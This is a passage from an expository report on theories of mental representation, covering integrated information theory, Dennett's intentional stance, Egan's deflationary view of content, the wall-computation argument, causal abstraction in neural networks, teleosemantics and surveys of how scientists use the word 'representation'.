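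A more basic problem is that much of the mind isn't conscious. Even when they aren't thinking about it, most people believe that monkeys like bananas, and nobody is aware of the early stages of vision. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* dismisses the view as a general theory for this reason. In *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, Bourget (2010) defends a strong version, on which every state with underived content is conscious, so supporters of that version have to account for unconscious states.

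Angela Mendelovici says that the rest have no genuine content. She points out that people can still agree about what unconscious states do and what they correspond to in the world, and that it can be useful to treat them as if they represented things. Searle instead traces the content of an unconscious belief to the conscious thoughts it disposes someone to have. But a man might sincerely think that women and men are equally able and still treat women as less able, and it is natural to say he has an unconscious sexist belief. Uriah Kriegel's account can allow for this, because he thinks an unconscious state has a content if a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would ascribe that content to it. Bourget and David Pitt suggest that some apparently unconscious states may be experiences that their owner isn't aware of having.

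Mendelovici's answer is the simplest, but it gives up a useful distinction between a place cell, which helps a rat find its way, and a tree ring. The two differ whether or not the rat is conscious of the cell's activity. If only conscious states have content, we need another word for what the place cell does, and most of the theories in this report could be theories of that.

### A structure of causes and effects

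Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also identifies meaning with experience, but it includes a proposed method for calculating the structure of an experience from its physical basis. In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) give the example of Alice, who sees that a house is on fire and texts Bob. Shannon's theory can measure the information in her message, but not its meaning. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi locate the meaning in Alice's experience of seeing the fire and Bob's experience of imagining it. In their view, Alice communicates that meaning only if the two experiences have similar structures.

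The theory starts from five features that its proponents regard as true of every experience. An experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, is unified, has definite limits and has a structure. The next step is to look for a physical system whose effects on itself have corresponding features. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. Treat the system as a set of units, such as neurons. Find the probability of each possible next state by setting the units to a given state and seeing what follows.
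2. For each group of units, find the division into parts that makes the least difference to how the group constrains its own past and future. The amount lost is a measure of how unified the group is. The group that loses the most, compared with any that overlap it, is a complex, and it is what has the experience.
3. For every subset of the complex, find the cause and the effect within the complex that its present state picks out. If dividing the subset would lose some of this, the subset with its cause and effect counts as a distinction.
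4. Find where the causes and effects of different distinctions overlap. These overlaps are relations.

Together, the distinctions and relations form the cause-effect structure. Each distinction or relation has a value, φ, that measures how much would be lost by dividing it. The sum of these values, Φ, is the quantity of consciousness. The structure is supposed to account for everything about how the experience feels, and therefore for everything the experience means to its subject.

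Integrated information is different from mutual information. Two units that copy the same input, like A and B in the first two-unit network, carry information about each other, but they have no integrated information as a pair because neither affects the other. History doesn't matter either. Swampman's experiences would mean what Davidson's do from the first moment, and a glass of XYZ would mean to Twin Oscar what a glass of H₂O means to Oscar.

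### What a stimulus does

On this theory, light from a tree doesn't deliver a meaning for the brain to decode. It triggers a state, and the brain's own connections determine what that state means. William Mayner, Bjørn Erik Juel and Tononi develop this idea in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*. They note that 85 to 90% of the connections to the primary visual cortex come from within it, and fewer than 1% from the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. (A small share of the connections can still have a large influence, as it must if people are to see what is in front of them.)

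To measure how far a stimulus is responsible for the state of some group of units, they define a triggering coefficient:

t = log₂(p / q) / log₂(1 / q)

Here p is the probability of that state given the stimulus, and q is its average probability across all possible stimuli, treated as equally likely. If the stimulus doesn't make the state more likely, t is 0. Suppose a group of cells is in a certain state a quarter of the time on average across all stimuli, but half the time for this one. Then t is log₂ 2 divided by log₂ 4, or 0.5. If the stimulus always produced the state, t would be 1. The coefficients should be close to 1 for what a person sees while awake and close to 0 for what they dream.

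Perceptual richness is the amount of meaning that a stimulus triggers. It equals the sum of the φ values of all distinctions and relations, each multiplied by its triggering coefficient. A relation's coefficient is the average coefficient of the distinctions it connects. A strong response to a stimulus is therefore not enough for a rich perception. In deep sleep, sounds still activate many parts of the brain, but the theory's proponents think the brain can't then support much of a structure, so the sleeper experiences almost nothing.

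Mayner and colleagues applied these definitions to two simulated systems, B1 and B2. Each had thirteen units that could be on or off. Eight copied a row of eight sensors, four detected patterns in the copy, and one turned on if any of those four did. B1's detectors responded to a short "segment" of two or three neighbouring active sensors (01110, 01100 or 00110). B2's detectors responded to an odd number of active sensors in the centre (01110 or 00100).

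When B1 was cut off from its sensors and every unit was off, the calculation still gave 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations. Units that aren't firing still constrain what happens next, so on this theory they contribute to meaning. The pattern 01110, which both systems detect, put all thirteen units into the same state in B1 as in B2, but the two cause-effect structures were different because the detectors would have responded differently to other patterns. Mayner and colleagues conclude that B1 interprets the stimulus as a segment and B2 interprets it as a centred odd pattern. A decoder that had only the activity on that occasion couldn't have told the two systems apart. Because their internal wiring differs, the systems aren't inner duplicates that differ in meaning.

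The simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. The researchers assumed that each system was suitably unified, and calculated only part of its structure because the whole was too large to compute. The calculation shows that the structures differ, but nobody worked out the meaning "segment" from one of them alone. The researchers had designed the detectors, so they already knew what B1 was for.

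### Matching an environment

Because a single stimulus can trigger a rich structure by chance, Mayner and colleagues use a sequence of stimuli to measure how well a system suits its surroundings. They add up the values of the distinctions and relations that the stimuli trigger, counting any that recur only once, at their highest value. This total, called perceptual differentiation, is high when the stimuli trigger structures that are both rich and varied. Matching is the average amount by which the differentiation for stimuli from an environment exceeds that for random stimuli, over whichever stretch of the sequence makes this difference largest.

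The researchers simulated one environment that often produced segments and another that often produced centred odd patterns, and ran 32 trials of four stimuli in each. B1 matched the first environment better and B2 the second, as expected, because the researchers had designed them that way. They think evolution and learning would produce a similar fit in animals, but neither system learned anything in the simulation.

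Nobody can calculate a brain's full cause-effect structure, so experimenters measure how varied its activity is instead. In an earlier fMRI study by some of the theory's proponents, activity in the cortex was more varied when people watched a film in the right order than when they watched a scrambled version or television static. These results fit the theory, but they also fit any theory on which the brain does more with things it recognises.

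### What follows for computers

According to Mayner and colleagues, computers have the wrong internal organisation for a large cause-effect structure, because their parts form separate modules and signals mostly flow in one direction. They think a computer might soon behave just as a person does without anything meaning anything to it. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) extends this to a computer that simulates a human brain in great detail, but allows that a silicon brain would be conscious if its parts affected one another much as neurons do. On this view, consciousness depends on how the hardware works, not on what it is made of or which program it runs. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) gives a worked example in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a very different cause-effect structure from that system.

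So if someone runs B1 on an ordinary laptop, the laptop doesn't see a segment. The same is true of a language model on such hardware. Editing the Othello model's record of the board would still change its predictions in the same way, but the record would mean nothing to the computer. Mayner and colleagues suggest that one could still measure an "extrinsic" kind of matching in a machine, using the mutual information between its inputs and its hidden units. Outside observers could use this measure, but it would not measure meaning for the machine.

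Not everyone finds the argument about computers clear. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers has publicly asked why, on this theory, a computer of the standard design couldn't be conscious. Others doubt that a system's internal causal structure is the right level to look at. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats it as only one of five levels of description on which consciousness might depend, including the system's computations and its relation to its environment. Behaviour can't show which level matters if two systems with different structures can behave identically.

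### Could such a meaning be wrong?

Mayner and colleagues also exposed B1 to an environment that produced only segments of two, which sometimes overlapped and looked like a segment of three. In another environment, every sensor came on at random, and the same pattern occasionally appeared. In both cases, B1's state and cause-effect structure were the same as when the environment actually produced segments of three. According to the theory, B1's experience would therefore have had the same meaning in all three environments, even though two of them produced no segments of three for it to refer to.

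Whether B1 was mistaken in those two environments depends on what its state represented. If the state meant "three neighbouring sensors are active", it was true every time, but if it meant "something out there makes segments of three", it was true only in the original environment. The cause-effect structure gives no reason to prefer either interpretation, because it consists only of what B1's units do to one another.

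Matching doesn't provide the missing standard of correctness, because it describes, by degree, how a system responds to an environment over many stimuli, whereas a mistake happens on a particular occasion. B1 could match its usual environment very well and still respond to a segment produced by background noise. Mayner and colleagues accept that meaning in their sense needn't refer to anything. They compare the link between an experience and its surroundings to an adaptation, "an interpretation that works well enough", rather than to a representation in the usual sense.

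Charles Siewert, a defender of phenomenal intentionality, would say that an experience already has a standard of correctness. If it looks to someone as if there is an X-shaped thing in front of her, her experience is accurate if there is one and inaccurate if there isn't. If this is right, and a cause-effect structure accounts for everything about how things look, then the structure must also determine what would make the experience accurate. It isn't clear how it could. The structure might resemble the layout of things in space, but structural correspondences are easy to find, and B1's structure would fit many other arrangements equally well. Mayner and colleagues themselves note that B1 would perceive random noise as spread out in space, although the environment that produced the noise had no spatial structure.

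They do accept that it is often useful to describe a well-adapted animal's percepts as representing its surroundings, because evolution and learning have fitted its brain to them. But that description depends on the animal's history. Suppose that two identical copies of B1 had adapted to different places, one with real segments of three and the other with overlapping pairs. The pattern 01110 would trigger the same experience in both, but if adaptation determines what the experience represents, it would represent a segment of three in the first copy and an overlapping pair in the second.

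## Does representation depend on whoever explains the system?

A biologist who wants to know how frogs survive might say that the firing in a frog's visual system means "food". A colleague who studies how the visual system finds prey might say that the same firing means "small dark moving thing". Most of the theories so far imply that they can't both be right about what the firing represents. But perhaps they are just describing the same activity for different purposes. If so, what the firing represents depends partly on who is explaining the frog, and why.

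### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work it out from the thing's physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, ask what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer takes the intentional stance, because calculating its next move from its voltages would be hopeless. She assumes it wants to win and has noticed that her queen is undefended, so she expects it to take the queen.

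In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. He denied that this makes beliefs merely a matter of the observer's interpretation. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of their particles, and who have never thought of anyone as having beliefs. A Martian and a human overhear a woman on the phone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner. She asks him to buy some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by an immense calculation, and can't see how the human did it. The human's prediction would come true for any of several routes and shops the husband might choose. Dennett concluded that the Martian has missed a real pattern, though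 one that is visible only from the intentional stance.

On this view, a person has beliefs even when nobody is interpreting her, just as sugar is soluble even when it isn't in water. But the pattern in a person's behaviour is imperfect because people are sometimes irrational. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could ascribe different beliefs to someone and predict her behaviour equally well, and that there might then be no further fact about which was right.

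Ned Block objected that two systems could be equally predictable for very different reasons. He imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but it seems wrong to say that it believes anything. Dennett doubted that such a list could ever exist. That doesn't quite answer Block, whose point was about what intelligence is, not what engineers could build. The intentional stance also applies most naturally to whole people, animals and machines, but a neuroscientist also wants to know what a particular pattern of firing represents.

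### A theory and its gloss

Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, argues that the explainer's purposes help to determine the content of internal states too. One of her examples is a theory of reaching by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. To pick up a cup, the brain has to work out where the hand is, using signals from the muscles and joints, and where the cup is, using signals from the eyes. It then subtracts one position from the other:

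displacement = position of cup − position of hand

If the hand is at (2, 1) and the cup is at (5, 5), subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives the movement the hand has to make, (3, 4). A further computation turns this into changes in joint angles. A sailor who knew the positions of his ship and some buried treasure relative to his home port could use the same subtraction to set a course for the treasure.

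On Egan's view, the states involved have two kinds of content. Their mathematical content is the subtraction's input and output vectors. This belongs to the scientific theory, because the mechanism would compute the same function in any surroundings. Their cognitive content is what we would ordinarily say they represent, such as the positions of the hand and the cup. Egan calls this part of an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability the scientist set out to explain. The theory itself also includes facts about the environment, such as which internal states correlate with which things outside. Egan thinks these facts and the mathematics are enough to explain why the person succeeds in grasping the cup.

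In a Brains Blog summary of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan denies that any special relation between an internal state and the world makes the state a representation of one thing in particular. She doesn't dispute that such states are real or that they correlate with things in the world. In a comment below the summary, she applies this to the frog. A scientist might say the frog's internal state represents a fly to explain the frog's place in its environment, food to explain how it survives, or a small dark moving thing to explain how it catches prey.

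Error also depends on the gloss. In poor light, a mechanism that normally responds to the edges of objects might respond to a shadow. It is still computing the same function, but we say it has misrepresented the shadow as an edge because it has failed at the task we wanted to explain.

Egan argues that we choose a state's content partly to suit our audience, and illustrates this with a story about a textbook. Visua is a visual mechanism on Earth whose states correlate with the edges of objects. Its exact duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently, has states that correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps creatures there see where things are. A publisher wants to sell one textbook on both planets, so the writer says the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. The book sells badly on Earth because readers need an appendix to find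 out how edgedows help anyone see.

However, the audience plays a fairly small role in this story. Visua's states correlate with edges on Earth and with shadows on the other planet, no matter who writes the textbook. The writer decides only whether to use a specific word or a more general one. Orlandi (2026), in a review of Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*, makes a similar objection about toads. We may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but that doesn't mean they represent nothing or that we decide what they represent. Some descriptions are plainly wrong, given how the mechanism works and where the toad lives.

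Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that content can't be a mere gloss because neuroscientists need it to find the vehicles. The brain contains many overlapping signals. To pick one out, experimenters look for activity that correlates with, say, a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat the activity as representing that feature. They may later decide that the vehicle is the timing of the spikes instead of their rate, or a whole population instead of single cells. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the feature helps to determine the content but isn't itself the content, and that a provisional label can help scientists discover something without being part of the finished theory. This seems right, since the way we find a thing needn't be part of what it is. Both sides accept that correlations are objective, so the remaining disagreement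 is about whether the objective facts determine content completely or only with help from the scientist's purposes.

*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* defends realism about content and says that the system itself can provide what is missing. It argues that the differences the system can detect and decode limit a state's content, regardless of what researchers need.

A more general worry is that someone has to give the gloss, and that person has thoughts and purposes of her own. If her thoughts also have content only relative to a gloss, we seem to need another explainer, and so on. Egan does extend her account to ordinary beliefs. Orlandi reports that Egan compares describing someone's beliefs to giving a temperature. Saying that a room is at 20°C uses a number to pick out a physical property that isn't itself a number. Similarly, "she believes that it is raining" uses a sentence to pick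 out a complex of causes in someone's head. This makes the regress less threatening, because the causes are there whether or not anyone describes them. It is less clear that it accounts for the explainer's purposes, which are supposed to determine which description is appropriate.

In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Chirimuuta accepts much of Egan's account of science but not the conclusion that ordinary talk of representation is second-rate. If scientific explanations are designed to describe only causes, their not mentioning meaning is no evidence that meaning doesn't exist.

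### Could a wall run a word processor?

Egan's position depends on there being an objective fact about what a mechanism computes. Searle denied that there is. He claimed in the early 1990s that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because somewhere in it there was a pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as the program. Putnam had given a more careful argument of this kind in 1988. A very simple program shows how it works. The program alternates between two states, A and B, while the wall goes through four slightly different physical states:

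| Second | State of the wall | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ | A |
| 2 | w₂ | B |
| 3 | w₃ | A |
| 4 | w₄ | B |

We can now define "the wall is in A" as "the wall is in w₁ or w₃", and "the wall is in B" as "the wall is in w₂ or w₄". The wall then goes through A, B, A and B in the right order, and each of its states causes the next. We could do the same for a much longer program, as long as the wall never returned to exactly the same state. Like the 120 pairings of place cells with places, the match exists because we defined it that way. Searle concluded that something is a computer only relative to someone who interprets it as one.

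The usual reply is that running a program takes more than going through a sequence of states. A word processor that has just displayed "cat" would have displayed "cot" if someone had pressed a different key. The table doesn't specify what the wall would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers added in 1996 that a program's state usually has many parts, such as the letters in a document, and that each must correspond to a separate part of the machine. That part of the machine must be able to vary on its own and have the right effects when it does. No part of a wall corresponds in this way to the second letter of "cat".

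*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops a causal account of this sort, drawing on research on artificial neural networks. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed description of a system and a simpler one. Roughly, a network carries out a simpler procedure if changing one of its internal states has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the procedure. Researchers who edited the Othello model's record of the board, or replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, were looking for such effects, which don't depend on how anyone interprets the network.

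Causal constraints exclude the wall, but they may still allow more than one description of a real computer. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, discusses an electronic gate that works like this:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| Low | High | High |
| Low | Low | Low |

If high voltage means "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes "or". If low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so it computes "and". Suppose two robot arms use this gate, and each has a pressure sensor on both sides of its grip. In the first arm, the sensors produce a high voltage when touched, so a high output means that there is pressure on at least one side. In the second, they produce a low voltage when touched, so a low output means that there is pressure on both sides.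 Shagrir argues that we would explain the first arm's movements by "or" and the second's by "and", although the gate is the same. So the mathematical content seems to depend on what the voltages represent, which Egan counts as part of the gloss.

This is a problem for Egan's division between theory and gloss, but it doesn't help Searle much. How the sensors respond to pressure is a fact about the arm, and an engineer who got it wrong would make bad predictions, so what a gate computes may depend on its surroundings but not on an observer.

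### Representation as a tool

Some philosophers think we should ask what calling something a representation allows scientists to do. Richmond gives the example of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon. Researchers came to understand its gears by treating them as standing for the sun, the moon and the relations between their motions, in effect using astronomy as a model of the machine. Richmond thinks neuroscientists do the same when they say that a brain area represents faces. They use the relation between an object's visible features and its being a face as a model of what causes what inside the brain.

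When scientists describe some responses as misrepresentations, they are then identifying the cases the model can leave out. If someone gives a "face" response because she is tired, a scientist may set it aside. But if many people see faces in electrical sockets, the mistake may reveal how the mechanism works, so a good model should include it.

Richmond stresses that this isn't a theory of what representation is. One person's hippocampus would make a good model of another's, but it would be absurd to conclude that everyone's hippocampus represents everyone else's. He also thinks some models are better than others, because models have to match what happens in the brain. He leaves aside whether representation is a further property that some brain states have.

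In *What are representations for?*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) offers a pragmatic account of what makes something a representation. She separates several things that people mean by the word, including a person's conscious thoughts, neural activity that varies with something of interest, and anything that plays the role of standing for something. Her own proposal, which covers both brains and artificial networks, has two conditions. We must have a probe that lets us pick out the state and recognise it when it recurs. And when we intervene on the state, the effects must fit the role that we think the representation plays. The second condition excludes artificial groupings like the wall's "A".

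By this standard, the Othello model's record of the board is a representation, because researchers could find it and edit it with the expected results. The information about phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer is a doubtful case, because a probe could find it but removing it made little difference. Cao's account therefore fits how researchers work. It also makes the answer depend partly on them, since they choose the probe and the role, and different choices may suit different questions, but they don't choose whether the intervention works. Presumably a rat's place cells guided it before anyone had a probe that could find them, so it seems better to say that a representation is something a suitable probe *could* pick out.

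### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Egan and argue that the simplest kinds of mind have no content at all, however useful it may be to describe them as if they did. They think theories based on information and function can't solve what they call the hard problem of content, which is to explain in purely natural terms how a state could be true or false. Mann and Pain (2021) set out Hutto and Myin's argument and reply to it in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*.

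In some cars, a signal that tracks the daylight turns on the headlights when it gets dark. Hutto and Myin agree that animals contain many signals of this kind, that natural selection favoured them, and that they help to explain successful behaviour. But tree rings also carry information without being true or false, and Hutto and Myin think giving a state the *function* of varying with something doesn't make it true or false either. Such a state might guide an animal's response to a fly without having any true or false content about the fly. They think content in the full sense came only with social practices, such as making and challenging claims.

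Mann and Pain accept that information plus a function isn't enough, but argue that Millikan's theory includes more than those two. They call smoke a cue, because nothing produces it for the benefit of those who learn from it. A honeybee's dance is a signal, because it follows a rule that evolved in dancers and watchers together. The dance is true if there is nectar at the place it corresponds to. If there isn't, the dance is false, and that explains why the other bees find nothing. A bee could even dance correctly by accident, if a fault in its brain produced a dance that happened to point to a patch of flowers.

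A misleading dance seems to count as false, and not just as a failure like a heart that stops pumping, because the rule gives each dance its own condition for success. When the bees fly two hundred metres south and find nothing, we can say where the nectar would have had to be for the dance to succeed. A failing heart doesn't correspond to any way the world might have been. If being true or false requires more than this, it is fair to ask critics what, and Mann and Pain complain that few of them have said.

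John Haugeland tried to say what it would take for a creature to be objectively wrong. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. Every bird also avoids butterflies with a certain pattern of red and green stripes, although these are good to eat. Haugeland thought that biology gives us no reason to say that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, since this is simply how its detector works. To be objectively wrong, a creature would have to be committed to objects behaving consistently, so that it could check one test of colour against another. Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might itself turn out to be a matter of selected functions. That is possible, but it doesn't yet explain the commitment.

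Hutto and Myin also require a state to represent things in a particular way. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are the planet Venus. Natural selection seems unable to make such distinctions, because a frog that eats a fly eats the same thing however we describe it. Mann and Pain answer that Millikan explains cases like Venus by other means, so her theory doesn't need to meet this requirement. They also suspect that much of the dispute is about words, because both sides give the same account of the frog's eye, tongue and evolutionary history. Hutto and Myin even say that the frog's states are directed at things in the world, a property they call "Ur-intentionality".

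Views like Egan's keep talk of content without requiring it to describe anything substantial. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that this is not the compromise it might seem, because if content is only a convenient label, we no longer have a good reason to suppose that every kind of cognition involves it. According to the paper, Hutto and Myin's supporters would welcome that conclusion.

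### What scientists say

If scientists' purposes help to determine content, how they use the word "representation" matters. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) analysed 520 of 736 completed survey responses, from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. A large majority in each group said that cognition involves representations.

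The participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, for example of faces. They then rated six ways of describing the response, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". On average, the scientists accepted that the brain was "responding to" or "processing" the pictures and that it "carried information" about them. But they neither agreed nor disagreed that it "represented" them. Most answers were near the middle, so the neutral average wasn't the result of strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out.

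Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions to see what affected the answers:

- **Scale:** It made little difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole area.
- **Specificity:** Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if an area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses. For neuroscientists, the difference was too small to be significant.
- **Function:** Evidence that the area contributed to a wider network for recognising faces made no detectable difference to whether people said "represents".
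- **Error:** When an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the suggestion that it had misrepresented the house.

Favela and Machery suggest that scientists' concept of representation is imprecise and may not distinguish representations from natural signs, such as the spots that mean measles in Grice's example. They argue that scientists should either reform the concept or stop using it.

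The results are striking, but some have other explanations. "Neither agree nor disagree" is a sensible answer from someone who thinks a correlation isn't enough to show representation. The description of a wider network may not have changed her mind, because it didn't include the effects of silencing the area. It also covered what the area contributes now, not what natural selection or learning favoured it for. A single response to a house might just be noise.

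An earlier survey found slightly more agreement. In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) asked researchers who had published work on place cells or on decoding brain scans what they meant by representation, and received 102 replies. Nearly all the respondents mentioned both something in the brain and something it stands for, but they described the relation differently. Some said that the brain state carries information, others said that it encodes or resembles something, and one replied, "We don't know how the brain represents."

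Richmond (2023), in a commentary on Favela and Machery's paper, objects that their survey tested only one use of a concept, sorting things into those that fall under it and those that don't. Scientists also use concepts to borrow ways of thinking. Some researchers study misinformation as if it were a virus, and engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids. Asking engineers whether traffic *is* a fluid would miss this use. Richmond recommends testing what scientists can predict or explain once they think of something as a representation, as psychologists have done with the concept of function. Until someone does this, he argues, the survey gives us no reason to reform or abandon the concept of representation.

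This is a good reply to the call for reform, but it raises a problem for anyone who thinks that brains literally represent things. Nobody thinks that traffic is really a fluid. If neuroscientists use "representation" in the same way, their success with the word is no evidence that the brain contains representations.

In a discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Favela and Machery later considered a third option, which is that a vague word may help scientists in different fields work together, as "gene" has in biology. Favela would still prefer to get rid of "representation". Cao thinks that neuroscientists may use the word for activity that has little to do with thoughts, as long as nobody then claims to have explained thoughts. The neuroscientist John Krakauer says that a week on a neurology ward would convince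 anyone that mental representations exist, because diseases like Alzheimer's take them away. But he means what a person can think about, while the survey was about how neurons and brain areas respond.

### Success without an audience

Realists say that content explains why a system succeeds or fails, whether or not anyone is observing the system. On Shea's theory, a rat's internal map has its content because the map's match with the arena explains the rat's success. A rat with the wrong map would fail to find food even if no scientist ever studied the rat.

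Egan agrees that the correlations are real and explain success, but thinks that a scientist has to choose which of them to call the content. Orlandi suggests that a realist should explain why describing a system in terms of content works so well by saying that its states really do have content. This argument isn't decisive, because Egan can reply that the correlations and the causes inside the system explain why the descriptions work.

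The difference between these answers seems small for the rat. Scientists can choose to explain how it finds food or how it avoids a place where it once had a shock, and they may have to mention different facts about its map in each case, but their choice doesn't change those facts. Similarly, a doctor's decision to measure a patient's pulse rather than her temperature doesn't determine the reading. There are also facts about what sets off the frog's snap and about what made snapping worthwhile for its ancestors, whichever of these a scientist studies. The biologist and her colleague may be left to decide only which of these facts to call *the* content of the firing.
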